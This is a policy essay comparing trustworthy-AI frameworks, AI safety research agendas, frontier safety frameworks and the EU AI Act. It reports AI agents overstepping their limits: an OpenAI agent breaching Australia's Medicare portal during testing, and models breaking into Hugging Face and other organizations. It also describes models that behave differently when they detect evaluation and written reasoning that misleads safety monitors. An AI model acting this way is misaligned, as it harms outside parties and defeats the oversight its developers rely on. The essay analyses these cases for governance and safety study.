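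NIST already asks for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. It could add a short reminder that developers of highly capable agents should test those mechanisms on a system that has both a reason and the means to avoid them, such as an agent that has permission to start new programs and cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

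## How AI safety agendas frame the problem differently

AI safety agendas start from loss of control and catastrophic misuse, which trustworthy AI frameworks cover only marginally, if at all. The agendas first set out what damage the most capable models could do, then work back to the tests and safeguards that might prevent it.

The field's technical program took shape in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five problems for machine learning, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which grouped the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Extreme risks entered such agendas slowly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states at the start that its authors knew of no technical agenda that discussed explicitly, at any length, AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

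### The Singapore Consensus and the international report

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing systems that behave as specified, and controlling systems in operation. If a language model might help someone attack a power grid, for example, researchers would measure how much help it gives, train it to refuse, and monitor its use for suspicious requests. The text came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and staff from several government safety institutes.

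The participants came from rival companies and countries, so they looked for work they could share without putting anyone at a disadvantage. Song, Xue and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. One resilience measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who already has instructions from a model.

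Both texts cover only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI. The 2026 version explicitly leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it would also exclude the bank's loan model and the retailer's hiring tool. The texts share much more vocabulary than subject matter with trustworthy AI frameworks. Song, Xue and colleagues explain "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and describe their aim as making AI more trustworthy, not just more powerful.

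The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, so AI safety agendas also cover harms that are not catastrophes.

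### From a threshold to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy for its strongest models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The basic design has four parts:

- a *capability threshold*, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do
- a *test* of whether the model can do it
- the *safeguards* that the company must have in place if it can
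- a *decision* on whether and how to continue with development or release

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, includes a threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this threshold can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The definition doesn't mention any product or customer.

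In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a Critical capability in its Astra model, and it paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met this threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The rating determines which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only "High", according to a Korean summary of the announcement, also called *Path to Astra* (2026). A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. This makes sense for a cyber capability, since a model that can break into well-protected systems might do so from the developer's own test environment.

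OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes tighter security for the company's research environments and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI went ahead with these safeguards and has since released Astra. The Critical rating therefore made development slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

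OpenAI slowed Astra before it had a clear result, because its tests had not shown that the model was below the threshold. Companies rarely do this in a product review. In the NIST example, the retailer restricted its hiring tool after measuring a gap between men and women.

The framework has the same weakness as NIST's, because the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework while assessing Astra under it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* mentions that some companies have revised their frameworks after crossing a threshold. Revisions can make the rules stricter, but a limit the developer can move is a weak commitment. Even so, outsiders know which capability OpenAI was looking for and what it concluded.

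### Five points of comparison

| Question | Trustworthy AI frameworks | AI safety agendas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do people assess? | A system in its context of use, such as hiring for warehouse jobs | The capabilities and tendencies of a general-purpose model |
| Whose intentions are in doubt? | Mostly nobody's, because harm usually comes from error, bias or carelessness | Those of some users, and possibly the model's own aims |
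| What triggers action? | A planned use, or a test result the organization finds unacceptable | A capability threshold, sometimes before any product exists |
| What counts as evidence? | Results under expected conditions, and records of how people made decisions | Attempts to bring out the worst behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps attackers |
| Who is protected? | Applicants, customers and others whom a system's decisions affect | The wider public, including people who never use AI |

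Many of the other differences in the table follow from the choice of what to assess. Every product built on a model inherits its dangerous abilities, so safety assessors start with the model instead of the product.

Context still matters, though. OpenAI's threshold refers to "the right tools and access", and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluators record which tools, memory and other software they connected to a model, because these can affect the results.

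The word "intentions" needs some care when it refers to AI because, according to the 2026 text, scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any. In practice, alignment researchers therefore study behaviour. The worry is that a model will behave well in tests but differently elsewhere.

Neither tradition is as skeptical of developers as Metzinger, who warned that good AI makes an untrustworthy organization more effective. But the consensus calls for secure ways to give outside auditors deeper access to models, and it warns against "safetywashing", using safety to justify work that does not make anyone safer.

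The traditions also differ in what a test can prove. The retailer can estimate its shortlisting rates from a representative sample, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. A safety tester looks for the worst thing a model could do, but the worst behaviour found so far is only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which people found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. A model that resists a thousand attacks may still fail on the next one. Robustness testing, the part of trustworthy AI whose methods are closest to safety research, has the same problem.

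Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, found that one Claude model remarked so often on being under evaluation that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Trustworthy AI assessors rarely have to worry about this, because a loan model scores a test application the same way as a real one.

Safety researchers combine several kinds of evidence. One is the *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task, such as planning an attack, with and without a model's help. A developer can then use the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with stated assumptions, that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Critics can challenge specific claims in a safety case, which they usually can't do with a completed checklist.

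Trustworthy AI frameworks and AI safety agendas also aim to protect different people. A rejected job applicant is identifiable and can complain. If someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients may have had no contact with AI, and the developer could not have consulted them in advance. But this difference is getting smaller. The 2026 consensus includes priorities for child safety and for the mental health of chatbot users, where the victims are particular people and the harm is already happening.

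### What happens to bias, privacy and explainability

The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, according to one of its footnotes. Bengio explains in the foreword that, after extensive consultation, the team chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other work such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

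This division of labour is reasonable, and the report doesn't suggest that bias is unimportant. But governments that rely on the report will no longer see evidence about discrimination next to evidence about biological weapons.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* discusses privacy mainly as one of many topics for researchers to study in field tests, which examine how AI affects people in real life. Others include jobs, inequality, education and mental health. It also discusses privacy in the design of hardware that could prove to a regulator what a developer is running without exposing confidential information.

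Bias has no section of its own. The closest passage is about whose values a system should follow when people disagree. It warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for including many viewpoints distract from systematic bias and unequal power. The warning is sensible, but a developer could not use it to test a model for bias.

AI safety agendas also include explainability, but for a different audience. In trustworthy AI, an explanation is often for the person affected, such as a refused loan applicant. The consensus treats understanding a model mainly as a way for researchers to check it. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they study the model's internal workings, for instance to look for signs of deception. The consensus acknowledges that this may have no practical advantage over simpler methods. Even if it works, the results would mean little to a refused loan applicant.

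Both traditions face the problem of faithfulness, which came up earlier with Shapley values: an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. But a model may give a logical argument for an answer on a multiple-choice test when it actually chose B because the correct option was always B. Such an explanation misleads customers, but it is more serious for a company that relies on written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, because the safeguard no longer works.

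### The Medicare breach under both approaches

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the timeline. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and told the government by emailing a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Services Australia, the agency responsible, first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

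Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response to the incident, as Coker also reported.

The table shows which entries in the two traditions would have flagged the problem. The last three entries come from the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, which lists ten principles for managing AI agents.

| Entry | Would it have flagged the breach? |
| --- | --- |
| Security (NIST) | Probably not, because NIST mostly means attacks on the AI system, and here the AI system was the attacker |
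| Privacy (NIST and the European list) | Only afterwards, once someone knew that the agent had opened non-public files |
| Human agency and oversight (European list) | Yes, if the developer supervised test runs as closely as products |
| Accountability (European list) | It would have flagged the late notice, but not the breach |
| Critical cyber threshold (OpenAI) | No, because no OpenAI model had this rating in June |
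| Least privilege (Singapore) | Yes, in advance, if the agent had more access than its task required |
| Runtime assurance (Singapore) | Yes, while the agent was running, if the checks covered its actions on outside systems |
| Interruptibility (Singapore) | Only if someone had noticed in time to stop it |

The trustworthy AI entries perform badly partly because they depend on a context of use. OpenAI found the breach in its training and evaluation activity, which had no customer and no product team filling in an impact assessment. The European guidelines and the NIST framework cover development as well as release, so a careful developer could have treated the test itself as a use and listed its risks. But a developer asking the questions people ask about a product, such as who will rely on its answers, would not have thought to consider a government website in another country.

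The failure of the capability threshold is more surprising, because breaking into other people's computers is the danger it was written to cover. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and it first gave a model that rating in September. The breach appears to have involved a model without that rating, so those safeguards weren't required. A model can evidently do damage before its developer rates it dangerous enough to need the strictest precautions.

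The agent principles fit the case best, and they draw as much on ordinary computer security as on AI safety. The list came out in July, too late for this case, but security engineers had long advised giving any program only the access it needs. The consensus likewise considers many recent incidents preventable with existing methods.

The breach fits the milder category of "control incidents" that American agencies defined in October, but it was not loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could still investigate and change its systems. OpenAI took about two months to discover what had happened, and a shutdown procedure is useless during that time. For an agent, detection therefore matters at least as much as the shutdown procedure that both traditions recommend.

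### Which harms should come first?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main complaint against AI safety the *distraction argument*. Critics say that a focus on improbable disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalized groups. They argue that justice for those groups then has to wait until the speculative dangers are gone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that some papers go further and argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed AI systems often lack.

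Safety researchers can reply that a list based on observed harms will miss any harm that has not happened yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Waiting to act is also riskier with some harms than with others. A regulator can gather data on a biased loan model, then have the model corrected and compensate the people it refused. But nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, or recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years.

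A criticism in the opposite direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the *scoping argument*, is that demands for justice or inclusion are too general for engineers to build into a model. This seems weak to me for fairness, because researchers have several exact definitions of it and the hard part is choosing between them. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty, since they must decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

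The claim that AI lacks dangerous abilities is now hard to defend, given the Astra rating. But the argument that safety work takes resources from work on present harms doesn't depend on that claim. The international report dropped bias and privacy, which is a small, documented case of safety work narrowing in scope. To prove the argument about resources, critics would have to show that work on present harms lost funding or staff because safety work gained them. Roytburg and Miller set out both arguments without judging them, and measure collaboration rather than funding.

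Some harms no longer fit the division between present and future. In a UNICEF study cited in the 2026 consensus, 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. This is a present harm to identifiable people, but it is also deliberate misuse, often with models whose safeguards users can remove. Proposed remedies include filtering the training data and making safeguards harder to remove. Researchers propose the same remedies against biological weapons, so money spent on one problem can help with the other.

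### Proposals to join the two fields

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that AI safety is already broader than its reputation suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic papers for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after removing those that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with safe AI or applied only to one narrow field.

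The review sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on mislabelled or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems resisting correction, and included a few papers on the threat from superintelligence. Privacy violations and models that nobody can explain came under "lack of monitoring", so safety research already covered two of the trustworthy AI properties.

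Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. In their view, defining AI safety by existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and create resistance to useful safety measures. They still consider existential risk an important subject.

The finding depends heavily on the search. The search term "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. The review also mostly excludes preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of extreme risk takes place, and it ends in November 2023, before most work on today's agents. The researchers acknowledge these last two limits. Their study shows that a broad definition of AI safety is possible, but it is weaker evidence of what organizations with "AI safety" in their name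 work on.

The follow-up by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh is better evidence on that question because it adds preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. A language model scored how much each paper engages with the other field and how much it combines ideas from both.

| Type of engagement | Papers | What it means |
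| --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total | Little or no discussion of the other field's ideas |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | Both fields' concerns appear side by side, with little debate between them |
| Critical bridging | 59 | The paper discusses disagreements and looks for shared problems |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | The paper rejects the other field's framing |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers confronted AI safety, but that was over four times the share of safety papers that confronted ethics. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but rarely more than in passing.

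The exact counts of the rare types are uncertain. Agreement between the researchers' scores and the model's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Still, a few dozen misclassified papers would not change the main result.

Roytburg and Miller found a similar divide among people. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection depends heavily on a few people. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both fields, so researchers are less specialized than the 83.1% figure suggests.

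Some researchers recommend shared research programs and venues for AI safety and AI ethics. A shared conference may achieve little by itself, because the two groups can attend separate sessions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the narrower proposal of working on problems that both fields already have, such as explaining models, building better benchmarks and designing effective governance. They leave open whether the fields' communities or values can ever merge. Papers that already bridge the fields often apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should learn.

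None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against attack, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. This looks like a missed opportunity, since robustness is on nearly every trustworthy AI list and in every safety agenda described here. Earlier research on classifiers found that adversarial training can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and safeguards on language models might have similar side effects. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents could also refuse students' harmless chemistry questions more often in Swahili than in English. Researchers could measure both rates with a single set of questions.

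## How the European list became law, and what was added to it

The European Union has turned parts of both traditions into law. In the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools and credit scoring, grew out of the expert group's seven requirements. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models address dangers like biological weapons and loss of control. Legislators added the rules for models during the negotiations, but those rules already apply, while the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

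### From the guidelines to the 2021 proposal

In a White Paper published in February 2020, the Commission first considered how to make the list binding. It concluded that existing laws covered some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law dealt specifically with transparency, traceability or human oversight. For high-risk uses, it suggested binding rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. It also wanted special rules for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

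Under the White Paper, a use would normally have been high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. Health care is a risky sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment software is not usually a risky use. Recruitment would have counted as high-risk in every sector, so the proposals covered the retailer's hiring tool from the start.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, with an annex that listed high-risk uses directly. The annex included hiring and credit scoring, so the bank's loan model would count as high-risk. The Commission's explanatory memorandum traced the requirements for these systems to the expert group's guidelines and mentioned the trial of the assessment list. This is direct evidence that the trustworthy AI tradition shaped the high-risk rules, although the trial had not tested whether the questions would work as legal duties.

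The legal scholars Smuha and Morandini called the step from ethics guidelines to a legal framework an "important milestone". Smuha had coordinated the expert group's work for the Commission.

The final Act also brought back some of the red lines that the expert group had dropped. It covers three of the four subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires developers to make sure that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI. It leaves out the fourth subject, autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses.

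### Which requirements became duties

The European Parliament wanted to apply most of the list to every AI system. Its June 2023 position included an article with six general principles, which were all of the expert group's seven requirements except accountability. In the final AI Act, the list appears only in the preamble, where Recital 27 refers to "seven non-binding ethical principles", although the expert group had called them requirements. The binding versions are mostly in Articles 9 to 15 and apply only to high-risk systems.

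| Requirement of 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems | What stayed voluntary or fell to other rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | Wider protection of free choice, apart from a ban on harmful manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
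| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: suitable, well-managed data | Privacy itself, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the organization that uses the system | Telling people they are dealing with AI, which is a duty under a separate article |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: look for bias in the data and reduce it | Diverse design teams, consulting the people affected |
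| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Reducing environmental impact |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 12: records that an authority can check | Little, since other articles add quality management and penalties |

Article 95 encourages companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as the environment, inclusive design and the effects on vulnerable people. A company can also use a code to apply the high-risk rules to a system that isn't high-risk. Companies could do all this before the Act, so Article 95 adds little except official encouragement.

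Well-being is the only requirement with no counterpart in Articles 9 to 15, and fairness became much narrower. The expert group wanted developers to choose a definition of fairness and consult affected communities about it. Article 10 instead requires the bank to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. It does not specify whether approval rates, error rates or precision should be equal across groups, and it sets no limit on the gap between groups.

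The Act does address the conflict between data minimization and fairness audits. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. But the law doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability, so data on disability may still be missing.

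Article 14 is closer to the expert group's text. The people who oversee the hiring tool must be able to interpret its scores, avoid relying on them too much, ignore a score, and halt the tool with a "stop" button or something similar. As in the 2020 assessment list, the rules on stopping a system make no provision for one that resists.

The bank has two further duties that bring the law closer to the original list. Before using the loan model, it must assess the model's effects on fundamental rights. This rule covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it would not normally cover the retailer. The bank must also give refused applicants who ask a meaningful explanation of the model's role in the decision, and the retailer must do the same for rejected job applicants.

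### Is a trustworthy system one with acceptable risks?

Article 9 requires the developer to identify the foreseeable risks of a high-risk system, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

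Their argument depends on the law's purpose. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarizes the EU's reasoning that regulating the risks will increase trust, people will then use more AI, and innovation will follow. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that this outcome is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

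If a benefits office uses software that meets every requirement of the Act, a claimant who has had bad experiences with the office may still distrust it. Another claimant may trust a faulty system because it looks official. A developer's finding that the risk is acceptable would not change either person's mind, and it would be the developer's judgement, not that of the claimants who bear the risk.

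A defender of the Act can reply that legislators need a test that inspectors can apply. An inspector can check how a company identified and reduced the risks of its loan model, but can't make customers trust the model. Product safety law for lifts and toys works in much the same way.

Another response keeps acceptable risk as the test but tries to make it more precise. The 2021 proposal told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which could mean spending without limit. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino worried that companies would instead set the limit wherever it suited them. They preferred Parliament's amendments, which asked for reasonable risk management. The final Act goes some way towards this. It covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or information, and asks developers to reduce them as far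 as technically feasible.

These replies make a good case for acceptable risk as a legal test, but they don't justify calling a system that passes it trustworthy. The Act also leaves open who has to find the risk acceptable, since legislators made it voluntary to consult the people affected.

### How standards are supposed to supply the tests

Engineers cannot tell what to measure from words like "acceptable" and "appropriate". Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. The EU addresses this with *harmonised standards*, technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law.

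For the hiring tool, the process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on accuracy.
2. A committee, in which companies have many of the seats, writes down how to choose a metric, run the tests and report the results.
3. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The developer follows the standard, and an authority that disputes the tool's compliance has to show why the presumption is wrong.

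The standards matter more because most developers will assess their own systems. Among the uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The developer of the hiring tool would do its own assessment, sign a declaration and put the tool on the market.

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted faster procedures, hoping to publish the main texts by the end of 2026. Their first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, was released that month. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 cannot stand in for these standards, because ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing an organization and its aims, while the Act is about the safety and rights of people affected by a product.

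In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules, citing late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

Even finished standards may leave the hardest choices open. A standard can specify how to measure the difference between shortlisting rates of 30% and 21%, but setting a limit on that difference would be a political decision. A committee writing for employers, banks and schools at once has good reason to leave that decision to each developer. The law would then have much the same gap as the NIST framework, except that an authority could demand the records and punish a company that had not kept them.

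### General-purpose models enter the negotiations

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It set duties according to a system's intended purpose, but a model that can write poems, code and job references has no single purpose. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's language model would have been responsible for faults in a model it couldn't inspect.

Legislators changed their approach several times. The dates of the two negotiating positions and the final deal are from European Sources Online.

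| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Compromise draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | Mentioned, mainly to exempt developers who had set no high-risk purpose |
| 6 December 2022 | Position of the Council, which represents the member states | Some high-risk duties, with details for the Commission to set later |
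| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", covering risks to health, safety, rights, democracy and the environment |
| 9 December 2023 | Deal between Parliament and Council | Duties for all general-purpose models and more for those with "systemic risk" |

ChatGPT came out only six days before the Council adopted its position, so it was not why governments began working on the subject, but it probably explains much of what followed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead.

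### The threshold and the duties

Articles 51 to 55 require every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

A model has *systemic risk* if it is among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

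operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. inno3's *Open source and AI* estimates that about a dozen suppliers worldwide have exceeded the threshold.

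The threshold is easy to check before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has booked. But it doesn't measure danger directly. A more efficient training method could produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a large model could be harmless. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, and lets the Commission designate smaller models or change the threshold.

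Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and other security threats.

### Where control and weapons appear

The AI Act mentions loss of control and biological weapons in its preamble, in *Recital 110*, but not in any of the four duties. The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, then dangers that "international approaches" had identified. These include deliberate misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes discrimination,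 disinformation and loss of privacy.

The expert group described self-improving AI in its 2018 draft but removed the description four months later. A similar idea appeared in the preamble of a binding law five years after that.

A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duties of its own. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

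- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each risk, the developer follows the steps of a frontier safety framework and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before going ahead. It must also send its framework and results to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission. Laux and colleagues' objection could apply here too, since the developer again makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

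The code ties loss of control to specific actions, which none of the European guidelines, the NIST documents or the OECD principles did. But signing is voluntary. A developer that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta declined.

Discrimination, by contrast, became less prominent as the code was drafted. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft it was on a list of additional risks for developers to consider, and it is not one of the final four systemic risks. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they don't have to run the full assessment for discrimination every time.

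### How much did safety organizations cause?

In its August 2021 comments on the Commission's proposal, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked for the law to cover general-purpose systems. This was about three months before such systems appeared in any draft. The timing suggests the institute may have put the subject on the agenda, but the Slovenian draft mostly exempted developers of these systems, the opposite of what the institute wanted.

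In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The following month, 12 members of Parliament who were working on the Act replied with an open letter. They shared some of the concerns, called other statements alarmist, and promised rules tailored to foundation models. Their reply is good evidence that legislators were listening, but weaker evidence that they changed course, because Parliament was already discussing such rules.

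Researchers from the other tradition wanted much the same thing. Also in April 2023, the AI Now Institute published a policy brief, co-written by Timnit Gebru, which argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, mainly because of bias, exploitation and the power of large companies. Smaller European firms had a commercial reason to agree, since they didn't want to carry all the legal responsibility for models bought from American suppliers. The general duties in Article 53, on documentation and copyright, reflect these concerns much more than fears of losing control of AI.

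The influence of safety ideas is clearest in the extra tier for systemic risk. The phrase about control and alignment in Recital 110 matches the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the list that follows, including the passages on weapons and on models copying themselves, closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. The negotiators reached their deal within the next six weeks. The wording therefore came most directly from other governments, which had taken advice from safety researchers and AI companies.

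Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international safety report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice.

Safety organizations were therefore early supporters of rules for general-purpose models, but they had many allies, and the rules might well have passed anyway. The safety organizations probably had more influence on which risks the rules emphasize. For example, the European law refers to models that train other models, and it is hard to see why it would without the safety tradition.

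### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models but postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses listed in the annex and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| First bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
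| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on sale before the high-risk rules apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without meeting the rules. However, developers of high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design does not change.

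The part of the law that came from the ethics guidelines is therefore taking effect later. A job applicant cannot yet rely on Articles 9 to 15, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. But a regulator can already demand safety documents from OpenAI.

The Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 specialists can examine a few incidents closely, but they would struggle to check every large model.

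Under the Omnibus, the AI Office will also supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on GPT, the same office would usually oversee both the model's systemic risks and the tool's treatment of women.

### The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then said that a Claude model had attacked three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject of the requests is whether models run in environments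 they can't break out of.

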